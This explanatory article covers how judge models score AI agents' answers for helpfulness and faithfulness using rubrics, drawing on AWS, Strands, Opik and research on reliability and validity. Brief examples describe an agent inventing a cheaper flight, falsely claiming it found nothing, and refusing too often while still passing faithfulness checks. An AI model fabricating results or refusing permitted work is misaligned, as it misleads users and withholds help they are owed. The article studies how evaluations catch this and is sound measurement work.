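# Scoring the helpfulness and faithfulness of AI agents' answers with a judge model and a rubric

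## What is a rubric score from a judge model, and how is it produced?

A rubric score is a rating that one language model, the judge model, gives to another model's output by following written instructions, called the rubric. The rubric defines what to rate and what each rating means. Developers use these scores to check AI agents, which are language models that work through a task in several steps and call tools such as a search engine or a booking database. Two common ratings are helpfulness, which is how well an answer serves what the user asked for or needs, and faithfulness, which is whether a given source supports what the answer says. For an agent, that source is the conversation history, which consists of the user's messages, the agent's earlier replies and any data its tools returned.

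Scoring with a judge model dates from 2023. Before then, automatic scoring of generated text mostly meant counting words. BLEU, a metric from machine translation, counts the short runs of words that a text shares with a reference text written by a person. This works poorly for open conversation, because two answers can mean the same thing and share no words, as with "Your cheapest option leaves at eight" and "The 8:00 flight has the lowest fare". A wrong digit in a price, meanwhile, barely changes the count, and many requests have no reference text. In 2023 Yang Liu, Dan Iter and colleagues published G-Eval, which had GPT-4 rate texts against written criteria. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) compared strong models' verdicts on chatbot answers with the preferences of 58 experts and thousands of members of the public. Models and people agreed more than 80% of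 the time, about as often as the human experts agreed with each other.

Judge models have since become standard in software for building agents. Strands Agents, for example, is an open-source toolkit with an evaluation kit that runs its judges on Anthropic's Claude 4 by default. Another example is Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Evaluations, a cloud service from Amazon Web Services (AWS) that evaluates agents already in use. It became generally available on March 31, 2026, with 13 built-in evaluators for response quality, safety, task completion and tool use, according to AWS's announcement, *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Evaluations is now generally available* (2026).

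### One turn, from question to score

Suppose a user asks a travel-planning agent for flights from Seattle to New York on March 15. The agent calls a tool named search_flights with an origin, a destination and a date. The tool returns a list of flights, which the agent reads before writing its answer. A turn consists of one user message, the agent's reply and any tool calls in between.

While the agent works, logging software records its operations in a log called a trace. AWS's *Strands Agents*, a guide to how the service reads these logs, shows records from a similar travel agent. Each operation has its own entry, called a span, which is tagged as a run of the agent, a tool call, or a call to the underlying language model. The service gets the user's prompt and the final answer from the entry for the agent's run, and the tool's name, arguments (SEA, NYC, the date) and result from the entry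 for the tool call.

The judge's only information about the turn comes from the trace, so gaps in the logging can distort its score. Strands Agents lists missing context among the common problems with its faithfulness judge and tells developers to verify that the log captures all messages and tool runs. If the search result were missing from the log, an agent that copied the fares correctly would appear to have made them up.

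Next, the evaluation software fills in the judge's prompt, which is a template with slots. AWS's *Create evaluator*, the guide to writing custom judges, gives two slots for rating an answer, one for the answer and one for the context, which includes everything from the previous turns plus the current user prompt and tool call. The rest of the template is the rubric. AWS's sample rubric is for an agent that should handle only weather and mathematics. The judge must rate whether the answer is good and accurate, disregard style and format, and assign "Very Poor" to anything outside those two subjects. The rubric then defines five labels, from "Very Good" to "Very Poor". "OK", for instance, means partly correct with notable errors or gaps.

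The judge writes its reasoning first and then picks a rating. AWS adds an instruction to the end of every custom rubric to enforce that order. The order matters because a language model produces text piece by piece, and each piece depends on the ones before it. The reasoning can therefore influence the rating only if it comes first.

In the last step, ordinary code looks up the number assigned to the judge's label. AWS's *Getting started with on-demand evaluation* shows a finished record from the helpfulness judge with the label "Very Helpful", the value 0.83 and a field for the written explanation. The judge read 958 tokens (words or pieces of words) and wrote 211. The score is less precise than its two decimals suggest, because the judge chose a phrase from a short list and 0.83 only marks that phrase's place on the list. Strands works the same way, with seven labels for helpfulness and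 five for faithfulness, and it counts a score of 0.5 or more as a pass.

A judge model may give the same answer a different label when it is run again, because language models usually choose their words with some randomness. Strands Agents describes differing scores for similar answers as expected behavior and advises running several evaluations and aggregating them. AWS's weather-and-mathematics sample sets the judge's temperature, which controls this randomness, to 1.0, while AWS's samples for comparing an agent's answers with known right answers set it to 0.

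### The two judges may see different things

In Strands, the helpfulness and faithfulness scores for the same turn may be based on different evidence. The faithfulness judge receives all prior messages and tool executions along with the latest answer. The documentation for the helpfulness judge lists the previous turns and the target turn, described as the user's query and the agent's response, but does not include tool results in that list.

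Suppose the search returned three flights and the agent reports a fourth that is cheaper and at a better time. A judge model can detect that the fourth flight is made up if it is given the search results, but without them this looks like the most useful answer. A high helpfulness score therefore does not confirm that the content is sound, and Strands recommends using the helpfulness judge alongside accuracy and faithfulness judges.

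In AgentCore, the slots a developer puts in the rubric determine what information a custom judge receives. AWS mentions tool calls in its description of the context slot but doesn't specify whether the slot also includes their results, although the service does read those results from the trace. This ambiguity matters for faithfulness, so anyone writing a faithfulness rubric would do well to test it on an answer supported only by a tool result.

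AWS sets the prompt, model and scale for its built-in judges, and customers cannot change them. AWS's *Evaluators* gives consistency as the reason, but it also says AWS will keep improving these judges. A change in an agent's average helpfulness score over a year may therefore reflect changes to the agent, AWS's revisions to the judge, or both.

### Turns, tool calls and sessions

A judge can rate more than single answers. Both systems distinguish three main levels. The middle one, somewhat confusingly called the "trace level" in both, covers one turn. AWS's *class EvaluationLevel* defines it as a single request-response cycle. Below it is the tool-call level, where the judge checks one call, for example whether search_flights was the right tool and whether the agent passed it the right date. Above it is the session level, which covers a whole conversation.

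Helpfulness and faithfulness are both rated for each turn. Both systems separately rate the whole session on whether the user got what they came for, and this rating can easily differ from the other two. An agent might answer six questions about flights clearly and truthfully and still never book the ticket. It might also give a muddled answer midway through a session that ends with the ticket booked.

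The level also determines the number of scores. A six-turn conversation produces six helpfulness scores, and someone has to decide whether to average them, use the lowest or use only the last. AgentCore returns at most ten results per request, by default the last ten, so a request to score a fifteen-turn session leaves out the first five turns.

Developers use these judges in two situations. The first is with a test set, a fixed list of requests that the developer writes in advance, runs through the agent and scores. Strands then reports the share of cases that passed and the average score. Because the requests stay the same, the developer can change the agent's instructions, run the list again and compare the results.

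The other is live traffic. AWS's *Evaluation types* describes online evaluation, which scores a sample of real sessions as they come in. The sample can be anywhere from 0.01% to 100% of sessions, and the example given is 10%. At that rate, about nine in ten bad answers reach users without being judged, so sampling is good for spotting trends but poor for catching individual mistakes. AWS also offers scoring on demand, for sessions a developer picks out, and in batches, for example to audit a past period.

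Live traffic also lacks reference answers, which partly explains why helpfulness and faithfulness are such popular ratings. On a test set, the developer can supply the right answer to each request for the judge to compare with the agent's reply. Nobody has the right answer to a question that a customer typed a minute ago, so AgentCore blocks custom judges that need reference answers from running on live traffic. A helpfulness judge needs only the request and the reply, and a faithfulness judge needs only the history, so both can run on both test sets and live traffic.

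### Faithful is not the same as correct

Faithfulness is related to correctness, which is whether an answer's content is true of the world, whatever the source says. An answer can have either property without the other. In AWS's *class BuiltinEvaluator*, the correctness judge rates factual accuracy, and the faithfulness judge rates support from the provided context or sources. Strands also ships a separate judge for each, but its overview page, Strands Agents' *Evaluators*, blurs the distinction by describing the faithfulness judge as checking "factual accuracy and groundedness".

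| | Correct: true of the world | Incorrect: false of the world |
|---|---|---|
| **Faithful: the history supports it** | The search tool returns a fare of $240. The airline does charge $240, and the agent reports $240. | The search tool returns an outdated fare of $240. The airline now charges $310, and the agent reports $240. |
| **Unfaithful: the history does not support it** | The tool returns nothing about baggage. The agent adds that the fare includes a carry-on bag, and it does. | The tool returns nothing about baggage. The agent adds that the fare includes a checked bag, and it does not. |

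People use the word "hallucination" for more than one of these cells. Broadly, it means content that a model presents as fact although its source does not support it or the facts contradict it, which covers every cell except the top left. A faithfulness judge can separate only the top row from the bottom. It gives the outdated fare full marks, which is correct by its own standard because the error is in the database. To catch that error, a judge would need the airline's current fare. Strands lets developers give its correctness judge a reference answer for cases like this, but without one the judge has little to use beyond its training.

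The bottom left cell causes the opposite problem. In one example in the Strands documentation, a user asks what the search results said about Python, the programming language. The agent replies that Guido van Rossum created it in 1991 and that it is the most popular language. The example rating is 0.25, a fail, because the search results contained none of this. The low score is fair because the user asked about the search results, but it does not mean the answer is false, since the part about van Rossum is true.

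### Reliability and validity

Two terms from measurement theory help in deciding how far to trust these scores. Reliability is how closely repeated ratings, or ratings by different raters, agree. Validity is how well a score reflects the property it is said to measure and supports the use someone makes of it. A bathroom scale that always reads five kilos too high is reliable but not valid. The literature on judge models does not always keep the terms separate. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), for example, treats "judgment validity" as one of four components of reliability.

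The simplest measure of agreement is the percentage of cases in which two raters give the same verdict. It flatters raters when most answers are good. If a judge and a person each pass 90 answers out of 100, they will agree on most of them even if neither has read a word. Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic for agreement between two raters, corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

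Here $p_o$ is the share of cases on which the raters agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each label. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is no better than chance. Suppose the judge and the person each pass 90 of the 100 answers and agree on 84. Chance agreement would be $0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.82$, so kappa is $0.02 / 0.18$, or about 0.11. If each had passed only 50 answers, the same 84% agreement would give a kappa of 0.68. Basic kappa also treats all disagreements alike, so "Very helpful" against "Somewhat helpful" counts as much as "Very helpful" against "Not helpful at all". For scales with ordered labels, statisticians use a weighted version that penalizes larger disagreements more.

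The intraclass correlation suits numerical scores and can handle more than two ratings per answer. If a judge rates each of fifty answers five times, the scores will vary because some answers are better than others and because the judge doesn't always give the same answer the same score. The intraclass correlation is the share of the total variance that comes from differences between the answers. If those differences contribute a variance of 0.04 and the judge's inconsistency contributes 0.01, the intraclass correlation is 0.04 out of 0.05, or 0.8. If the answers were all about equally good, so that their differences contributed only 0.01, it would drop to 0.5 even though the judge was no less consistent. The figure therefore depends on the set of answers as well as the judge, and it may not carry over to another set.

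*Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) uses a related measure, marginal reliability, and calls values above 0.7 acceptable, following a convention in psychology. The paper explains that at 0.7, 70% of the variance reflects true differences in quality and 30% is measurement error. But the calculation uses no human ratings, so it can only detect whether the judge responds to something consistently, and that may not be quality. A judge that scored answers by their length could still have a high marginal reliability.

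Testing for validity means changing the answer and checking how the score changes. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) requires a judge to keep its verdict when an edit doesn't affect the quality being judged, and to change it when a small edit does. In the flight example, a chattier tone shouldn't change the faithfulness score, but turning $240 into $420 should change it a lot. The paper tested seven judges in four domains, and human annotators decided which way each edit should move the verdict. Where the judges were at least 0.90 stable under harmless edits, they scored 0.945 on stability but only 0.319 on responsiveness to the edits that mattered.

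The paper also gives some reason to doubt agreement with people as a test of judge models. Predictors that used only the surface form of the answers reproduced 67.4% of the human votes in MT-Bench, the benchmark behind the 80% figure from 2023. The two percentages may not cover the same votes, so they are only roughly comparable, but a good part of that early agreement could have come from judges and people favoring the same surface features.

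## What does a helpfulness score measure?

A judge model rates helpfulness as its rubric defines it, and the published definitions leave a lot unspecified. One of the most detailed comes from Amazon Bedrock, AWS's service for running language models. AWS's *Anthropic Claude Sonnet 4.0* contains the full prompts that Bedrock uses when Claude Sonnet 4.0 is the judge. In the helpfulness prompt, helpfulness is "eager and thoughtful cooperation", and an answer is helpful when it satisfies the explicit and implicit expectations in the user's request.

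### Twelve questions, one rating

Below that definition, AWS lists twelve yes/no questions for the judge to consider. Three are about substance, namely whether the answer makes sense in context, solves the task and follows any instructions. Five are about fit, namely whether the answer has the right genre and style, suits its audience, has the right level of detail, is the right length and avoids clutter. The other four cover whether the answer anticipates the user's needs, whether it is interesting where that is desirable and plain where it isn't, whether a solution in mathematics or code is simple or even elegant, and whether a chat reply is a single turn with the right role label.

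According to the prompt, some of the twelve questions won't apply, and the more of the applicable ones the judge would answer with yes, the more helpful the agent's answer is. The judge writes a justification and picks one of seven labels. It doesn't write down an answer to each question or add up the yeses, and the prompt has no weights and no rule for turning the yeses into a label.

Suppose a user pastes in four fares and asks which is the cheapest, in one sentence. The agent replies in one clear sentence and names the second cheapest. Set aside the questions about anticipating needs, elegance and role labels. Of the nine that remain, the reply earns a yes on eight and a no on solving the task. Write $y_i$ for the answer to question $i$ (1 for yes, 0 for no) and $w_i$ for the weight a judge gives it, with the weights adding up to 1:

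$$h = \sum_i w_i y_i$$

A judge that weights all nine questions equally gives a score of $8/9$, or 0.89, which is close to "very helpful". A judge that puts half the weight on solving the task gives 0.5, the middle of the scale. Both have followed the prompt, which doesn't say how to weight the questions. A language model doesn't actually compute a weighted sum, but it still has to make this trade-off, and how it does so depends on its training. A developer who switches to a different judge model may therefore change what the score means without changing the rubric.

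The example also shows that truth affects the score only indirectly. None of the twelve questions is directly about whether the content is true, and "dubious facts" appears only as an example of something the answer might need to anticipate. A false answer can still lose points under "solves the task", but only if the judge notices the error. AWS has a separate prompt for correctness and tells the judge to ignore accuracy in the prompts for completeness and professional style. The helpfulness prompt has no instruction either way, so judges can also differ on whether to count accuracy. AWS's *Anthropic Claude Opus 4.5* includes a version for systems that look up documents before answering. It has the same twelve questions, but the judge also gets the chat history and the retrieved passages, which give it a chance of catching a false claim.

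### Other rubrics, other meanings

The helpfulness judge in Strands uses a shorter list of factors: relevance, completeness, clarity, tone, and whether the user can act on the information. It omits wit and elegance and, like the longer list, truth. Comet, the company behind the evaluation toolkit Opik, has a general prompt for rating the quality and usefulness of answers, and one of its six factors is whether the information is correct and reliable. A judge using Comet's prompt should therefore lower the score if it spots a false claim, while a judge using the Strands factors could reasonably ignore the claim.

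Opik also has a judge for helpfulness in dialogue. According to Comet's *Dialogue helpfulness*, it rewards replies that acknowledge the request, use the available context and offer guidance the user can act on. The judge receives only the text that the developer passes as the output, so that text has to include the whole conversation. In Comet's example, a user's VPN keeps disconnecting, the assistant suggests reinstalling the software, the user has already tried that, and the assistant asks for logs and offers to escalate. If the developer passes the conversation as a separate argument, the software discards it without raising an error, and the judge rates the request for logs without seeing the VPN problem. Comet's older documentation describes the judge as reading the reply in the context of the preceding turns, so a developer who learned the tool from it could easily make this mistake.

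A rubric can also settle the trade-offs that Bedrock leaves to the judge. Google Cloud's *Metric prompt templates for model-based evaluation* lets developers rank their criteria. In its sample rubric for summaries, any summary that brings in outside information gets the lowest score, however well it reads, and one that sticks to the source but ignores the instructions gets the second lowest. The rubric fixes the penalty for outside information, though two judges can still disagree about whether a summary contains any.

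The loose meaning of "helpful" comes from the data that developers use to train chatbots. In 2021 Amanda Askell and colleagues at Anthropic proposed that an AI assistant should be helpful, honest and harmless. A year later Yuntao Bai and colleagues, also at Anthropic, trained models on crowd workers' choices between pairs of answers, and largely let the workers decide what "helpful" meant. Balepur, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *A Good Plan is Hard to Find*, describe such choices as the de facto standard for feedback on helpfulness. They point out that this standard assumes people can tell which answer will help them. A judge model with a holistic prompt does much the same job as the crowd workers, and its score depends on a similar assumption.

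### The password-reset replies

Strands Agents illustrates its scale with four replies to the question "How do I reset my password?"

| Reply, in outline | Score | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Passwords are important for security. | 0.0 | Doesn't address the question |
| The user can reset it through the login page. | 0.667 | Correct but lacks detail |
| Four steps, from clicking "Forgot Password" to creating a new password, and a note that the link expires in 24 hours. | 0.833 | Clear, complete and actionable |
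| The same four steps, a reminder to check the spam folder, tips for a strong password and an offer to troubleshoot. | 1.0 | Comprehensive, proactive, anticipates issues |

A reply earns most of the marks for being on topic. A single sentence pointing to the login page, which many users would have tried already, earns two-thirds of the marks and comfortably passes. Listing the steps adds only 0.167. The last 0.167 is for anticipating problems, which is one of Bedrock's twelve factors but not one of the five in Strands. The top reply leaves out the 24-hour limit, which a user who opens the email two days later would want to know about. Tone and clarity have almost no effect on the scores here, since all four replies are polite and easy to read. The replies grow from five words to about seventy as the scores rise, so we can't tell from these examples how much of the gain is for length.

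Nothing in the rating checks the steps against the product. The second reply counts as "correct", but the example contains no manual, help page or tool result that would establish this. Suppose the user's company has its IT department reset all passwords. The three replies that pass would then send the user to a button that doesn't exist, and the only true reply would be the one that scored 0.0. Unless an earlier message happened to mention the IT department, the judge would have no way of knowing. (Whether the conversation supports details such as the 24-hour limit is a matter for the faithfulness judge.)

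### Does the score stand for the user's view?

Strands recommends its helpfulness judge for assessing user satisfaction and for measuring the practical value of an agent's answers. The judge's score reflects its own impression of a reply, which is different from both satisfaction and practical value, and those two also differ from each other. In the password example, the judge might rate the four steps highly and the user might say they are satisfied, but the user might still not get back into the account. If they do get back in, a month later they might be better off because they chose a strong password, or locked out again because they forgot it.

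The judge's impression tends to match that of people who read the conversation. In *GAUGE*, Bodhwani, Tran and Wei (2026) had three people rate 150 customer-service conversations and compared their satisfaction ratings with those of two judge models. The rank correlation, which is 1 for an identical ordering and 0 for no relationship, was 0.85 for one judge and 0.83 for the other, compared with 0.85 between the human raters.

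*Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2026) compared pairs of dialogues and found lower agreement. Two annotators rated each of 175 pairs, choosing the dialogue that the user would find more satisfying or marking the two as about the same. The criteria included helpfulness, tone and clarity, and excluded task success. Two judge models agreed with the annotators in 59.0% of ratings on average (kappa 0.337), while the annotators agreed with each other only 47.4% of the time (kappa 0.189). Part of the disagreement between judges and annotators came from ties. Annotators marked ties in 22% of their ratings, while one judge did so for 7.4% of pairs and the other almost never did. With ties left out, the judges matched the annotators 83.2% of the time on pairs where the two judges agreed with each other. So a judge may represent a reader's opinion about as well as another reader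 would, but that is a low standard when readers agree this little.

In both studies, the raters were outsiders guessing at someone else's experience. *LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI* (Sun, Lu et al., 2025) instead used ratings from actual users. Forty people each completed two shopping tasks with Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant, and filled in a survey. A language model then played each participant from a profile, did the same tasks and answered the same survey. Average helpfulness ratings did not differ significantly between the people and their simulated counterparts. This is weak evidence of agreement, because averages can match when individual ratings don't, and each simulated shopper rated its own session rather than a person's. A person and a simulated shopper ended up with the same product in only 1.3% of comparisons. The simulated shoppers also rarely reported frustration, while one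 real shopper complained that Rufus "got my gender wrong" and showed the wrong clothes.

Asking a judge model directly how satisfied people were with a conversation worked worst in *LLM-Rubric* (2025), where its predictions were less accurate than always guessing the average rating. Even after the researchers adjusted the judge's answers to fit each human rater, those answers explained only 5–10% of the variance in the ratings. Combining the judge's answers to eight narrower questions, with a similar adjustment, roughly halved the error of always guessing the average. The combined answers therefore explained about three-quarters of the variance, which is proportional to the square of the error. The percentage of factually correct sentences predicted satisfaction no better than the judge's direct answer did, so user satisfaction isn't a measure of accuracy either.

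This is hard to reconcile with the 0.83 and 0.85 in *GAUGE*. Its judges are much newer, which probably explains some of the difference. *GAUGE* also compared its judges with the consensus of three raters, which is easier to predict than an individual's ratings because each rater has their own habits.

Those habits matter when the score is supposed to represent a particular user. Bodhwani and colleagues had a language model play customers with different temperaments, and a judge model rate how satisfying each conversation felt. Anxious and skeptical customers got their tasks completed equally often, but their average satisfaction differed by 1.2 points on a seven-point scale. *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* (2026) includes a baseline judge that is told to predict the user's satisfaction from 1 to 5 without using any user profile. A standard helpfulness judge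 also knows nothing about the user beyond what the conversation reveals.

Users' own reports of their satisfaction are also an imperfect measure. *Understand User Opinions of Large Language Models* (2025) compared the star ratings that users gave to chatbots with what they told an automated interviewer. The ratings were much more lenient than the interview answers and correlated only weakly with their sentiment. Software scored that sentiment, so its errors may explain some of the mismatch. Still, a judge that predicted the ratings perfectly could miss much of what users thought.

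### Helpfulness and task success

The problem is more serious for task success. *GAUGE* uses conversations from τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks for a shop and an airline. Success on these tasks depends largely on checks such as whether the agent left the right entry in the database. The three raters, who didn't know the outcomes, rated each conversation from 1 to 7 on satisfaction, respect, clarity, perceived helpfulness and whether the customer would return.

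The helpfulness ratings were reliable, in that the raters agreed with each other. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement much as kappa does, was 0.80. But the ratings were not a valid sign of success. Their rank correlation with success was −0.129, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The agent had failed the customer's task in 63.3% of the conversations that scored 5 or more for helpfulness, compared with 57.3% of all 150. Ratings of the other four qualities were no better as a sign of success. All five correlated strongly with one another, so the raters seem to have been recording one general impression that the conversation went well.

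Bodhwani and colleagues capped one version of the agent at so few steps per conversation that it never completed a task. Raters still gave it an average satisfaction score of 4.64, compared with 4.15 for the standard version, which completed 67% of its tasks. Each average rests on few ratings, since the 150 conversations were spread over twelve versions of the agent. Still, every turn can be good in a conversation that stops partway, so a judge that rates one turn at a time would probably also miss that the task was left unfinished.

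Judge models can do better than this with the right instructions and evidence. *GAUGE* tested the same models in two roles on about 3,700 conversations, 40.2% of which had failed. In one role, the judge was a shopper who rated how the conversation felt, without seeing the tool calls or the task. In the other, it was an operations supervisor who saw both and put policy and task resolution first.

| Judge's role | Share of approved conversations that had failed | Chance of ranking a success above a failure |
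|---|---|---|
| Shopper | 32.7% | 0.49 |
| Supervisor | 20.0% | 0.73 |

The last column gives the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen success gets a higher score than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. The shopper's AUC of 0.49 is about what random scoring would give. Bodhwani and colleagues attribute the supervisor's advantage to its access to evidence. That is plausible, but the two roles also had different rubrics, so the comparison can't show whether the evidence or the rubric made the difference. The advantage was also smaller in the set of comparisons that included the human raters, where 47.6% of the conversations that the supervisor approved had failed. The Strands helpfulness judge seems more like the shopper, because its documented inputs don't include tool results.

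The supervisor's scores are a better guide to agents' success when averaged over many conversations. The averages put 25 agents in nearly the same order as their success rates, with a rank correlation of 0.94, but mostly because some of the agents were far better than others. When two agents' success rates were within ten percentage points of each other, the supervisor scored the worse one higher 31% of the time. Developers choosing between two versions of an agent will often face a gap that small.

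### Requests with no right answer

Software can check whether an agent changed a flight, but many requests have no outcome that software can check. AWS gives the examples of summarizing a policy document, drafting an email to a customer and recommending a course of action, and calls correctness in these cases "a matter of degree". Without a reference text for comparison, a judge has to assess the email on its own merits, and a holistic helpfulness rating records that assessment.

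The breadth of Bedrock's list is useful for requests like these. The same prompt works for an apology, a travel plan and a proof, because the judge decides which questions apply. A more precise rubric would have to be written for each kind of request, which is impractical when users can ask for anything. The impression an answer makes is also closer to what the user wants here. If an email is meant to sound friendly and clear, a reader's opinion of whether it does is good evidence, but a reader can't tell from an answer whether a booking went through.

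DataRobot's *Answer Quality*, part of the documentation for another evaluation toolkit, recommends its general rating for open-ended tasks with no single correct answer. Its judge gives a single grade from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, coherence and relevance. Developers can attach extra criteria to individual test requests, for instance that a refund email must mention the deadline. These criteria make the grade somewhat more precise, but only on a test set.

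### Benefit to the user

An answer can also look helpful, and be correct, without helping. Balepur and colleagues tested this by having language models write two step-by-step plans for answering each of 300 mathematics and trivia questions. The 126 participants first picked the plan they thought would help them answer faster and more accurately. They then received one of the two plans at random and tried to answer the question with it, using a calculator or a web search. This produced 5,584 comparisons and 4,388 attempts.

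A plan may look good merely because stronger participants happened to get it. The researchers corrected for this with item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates people's skill and the difficulty of test items together. Here an item is a question combined with a plan, and in outline the model is:

$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\gamma_i(\theta_j - \beta_i)}}$$

In this formula, $\theta_j$ is the skill of participant $j$, $\beta_i$ is the difficulty of item $i$, and $\gamma_i$ sets how sharply the chance of success rises with skill. A second equation models the time that correct answers took in the same way. Since the two plans for a question share everything else, the plan with the lower difficulty helped more.

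People's choices were barely better than chance at identifying that plan. The same was true of GPT-4o, a 2024 model that the researchers used as a judge and asked the same question, and of six reward models, which are trained to score answers the way people would. All were right less than 63% of the time, when guessing would get 50%. Participants did about equally well with the plans they had preferred and the ones they had rejected, so the result can't be explained by different plans suiting different people. Balepur and colleagues looked at 100 failed attempts by people and by an AI agent, and found that the trouble often lay in carrying out the plan's steps, which were themselves valid and would also have passed a correctness check.

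The questions had a three-minute limit, so this is still a very immediate benefit. It doesn't cover whether participants could solve a similar problem unaided a week later, and the Rufus study also stopped at a survey straight after the shopping. It may take much longer to find out whether an agent's advice was good for someone, as when a cheap fare turns out to have a connection that is impossible to make.

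## What does it mean for an answer to be faithful to the conversation history?

A faithfulness rubric has to define which material belongs to the source and what counts as support for an answer. Published rubrics define these differently, so the same answer can be fully faithful under one rubric and wholly unfaithful under another.

### Three rubrics

Amazon Bedrock has a general faithfulness prompt and a separate one for systems that look up documents. The general prompt, in the version AWS publishes for Claude Sonnet 4.0 as the judge, is lenient. The judge is given the model's answer and the prompt it responded to. An answer is unfaithful only if it clearly contradicts the context, or if the task, such as summarizing, requires an answer based on the context. (Read literally, the second condition makes every summary unfaithful, but AWS presumably means summaries that stray from the text.)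 In any other task, the model may use its own knowledge, "even if its claims are not verifiable". An evasive answer that contains no information is faithful by default.

AWS's one-line description of the same metric is stricter than the judge's full instructions. It describes a check for information that isn't in the prompt and can't easily be inferred from it. A developer who read only that line would expect the judge to mark down claims that the full instructions permit.

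In the retrieval prompt that AWS publishes for Claude Opus 4.5, the judge gets the retrieved passages and the answer, and estimates how much of the answer's information is in the passages or follows easily from them by common sense. It must ignore everything else, including whether the answer is missing information or untruthful. Unlike the helpfulness judge for the same systems, it receives neither the user's question nor the chat history. If a user mentions that they are flying with a dog and the answer refers to the dog, the faithfulness judge has no record that this detail came from the user.

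In Strands Agents, the judge checks the agent's statements against the whole conversation history, including tool calls and their results. It decides whether the statements are faithful to that history or contain what the documentation calls "fabrications, assumptions, or unsupported claims". The documentation makes no exception for the model's own knowledge or for evasive replies.

### The same replies under each rubric

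Strands illustrates its scale with three replies to the question "What did the search results say about Python?" The example doesn't include the search results, so we assume that they describe Python as a high-level programming language and contain nothing else. For the other questions in the table, we assume that the agent has the same search results and no material about passwords.

Only the three scores marked "documented" come from Strands. The other entries come from applying each rubric's wording, not from measurement, and a real judge model might give different results.

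| Question and reply | Bedrock, general prompt | Bedrock, retrieval prompt | Strands |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What did the search results say about Python?** They indicated that it is a high-level programming language. | All faithful | All present | 1.0 (documented) |
| **Same question.** Guido van Rossum created it in 1991, and it is the most popular language. | None faithful | None present | 0.25 (documented) |
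| **Same question.** They showed that it is a programming language. It's also the fastest language. | About half faithful | About half present | 0.5 (documented) |
| **Tell me about Python.** Guido van Rossum created it in 1991, and it is the most popular language. | All faithful | None present | Probably 0.25 again |
| **How do I reset my password?** Four steps, and the link expires in 24 hours. | All faithful | None present | 0.0 or 0.25 |
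| **Any question.** I'm afraid I can't help with that. | All faithful | Unclear | Unclear |

The rubrics roughly agree on the documented replies because the user asked about the search results. That task requires an answer based on the context, so the general prompt is strict. If the user says "Tell me about Python" instead, the reply about van Rossum goes from the bottom of the general scale to the top. The change can't affect the retrieval prompt's score, because its judge isn't given the question.

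The general prompt has a further problem with agents, because its judge is given what the developer recorded as the prompt, which may not include search results that arrived later through a tool call. The judge would then have the requirement that the answer rest on the search results, but not the results needed to check it.

### The link that expires in 24 hours

Strands rates the password reply "very helpful", but if no help page or earlier message covers password resets, the conversation doesn't support any of it. A generous judge could still accept the four steps as common knowledge, because most websites handle resets similarly. But reset links can last for an hour on one site and for days on another, so an agent without the help page could only guess the 24-hour limit.

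The one-hour limit on the link is useful to the user if it is true. Including it should raise the helpfulness score, because the answer is more complete, and lower the score under any strict faithfulness rubric. If the link does expire after an hour and the answer omits this, the user may leave the email until the evening and find that the link no longer works. Neither judge can check whether the limit is real, and the faithfulness judge can establish only that nothing in the conversation confirms it.

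The conflict gets worse as helpfulness scores rise. The top-scoring reply gets its extra marks for additional advice, none of which is supported by the conversation either. The reply "I'm afraid I can't help with that" is perfectly faithful under Bedrock's general prompt, but unhelpful.

A developer can often avoid the conflict by giving the agent a tool that fetches the help page. If the page mentions the 24-hour limit, both judges will give the same sentence credit. A low faithfulness score on a helpful answer is therefore a good reason to check what the agent could have looked up before telling it to write less.

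### Why evasive replies count as faithful

A refusal such as "I can't help with that" makes no claim about the subject of the question, so it has no information to count. The labels in Bedrock's retrieval prompt run from "none is present" to "all is present", and either end of the scale fits such a reply. Under the general prompt, these replies are faithful by default, which avoids the problem.

Other vendors have similar rules. LayerLens' *faithfulness implementation* says faithfulness concerns the claims an answer makes, not the model's willingness to answer, and leaves a separate judge to decide whether a refusal was appropriate. Langfuse's *How to evaluate RAG faithfulness with LLM-as-a-judge*, a guide to judging systems that answer from retrieved documents, advises developers to count only factual statements as claims. It excludes hedges, questions to the user and statements of inability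 because penalizing them would discourage honest behavior.

Langfuse's example of a statement of inability, "I could not find this in the documentation", is also a claim about the history, and it can be false. If the search tool returned three flights and the agent replied that it couldn't find any, the reply would contradict the log, but a judge following Langfuse's rule would skip the sentence. LayerLens has a narrower rule, which excuses a refusal only if the context is insufficient, so the judge has to check the context first. This seems right for agents, since they often report on what their own searches found.

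An agent that refuses too often will pass a faithfulness check, so you need another score to detect the problem. AWS's prompts for completeness differ on whether to penalize false refusals. One of the Sonnet 4.0 prompts has the judge rate an answer as incomplete if it says there isn't enough information when there is. The Opus 4.5 prompts have the judge treat such an answer as complete, "regardless of whether that is true or not", so the helpfulness and correctness judges have to penalize it instead.

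### Whose statements count as evidence?

A retrieved document usually has one author, but a conversation history contains statements by the user, statements by the agent and data from tools. The Strands definition treats them all the same, even though they aren't equally trustworthy.

An answer can be faithful to the conversation history and still be wrong, because the history includes the user's own mistakes. Suppose a user with a non-refundable ticket writes, "My ticket is refundable, so how do I cancel it?" The agent replies that since the ticket is refundable, the user will get the full fare back. The user's message supports this answer, so it is faithful to the history, but the user cancels and loses the money. If the agent had instead corrected the user from its general knowledge of that type of fare, nothing in the conversation would have supported the correction. A judge using Bedrock's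 general prompt might even decide that it contradicts the context.

Some tests deliberately reward this kind of deference. QCRI's *FaithEval* describes a benchmark that measures whether a model sticks to the context it receives even when that context is flawed or contradicts common sense. This is a sensible way to test whether a model can set aside what it learned in training, but a poor guide to how an agent should treat a customer's mistake.

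Excluding the user's messages doesn't work either, because the user is the only source for their travel dates, their budget and the dog. A reasonable rule would accept the user's word about what they want and their own circumstances, but not about the airline's terms. The distinction isn't always clear, since "my ticket is refundable" is about both the user's circumstances and the airline's terms.

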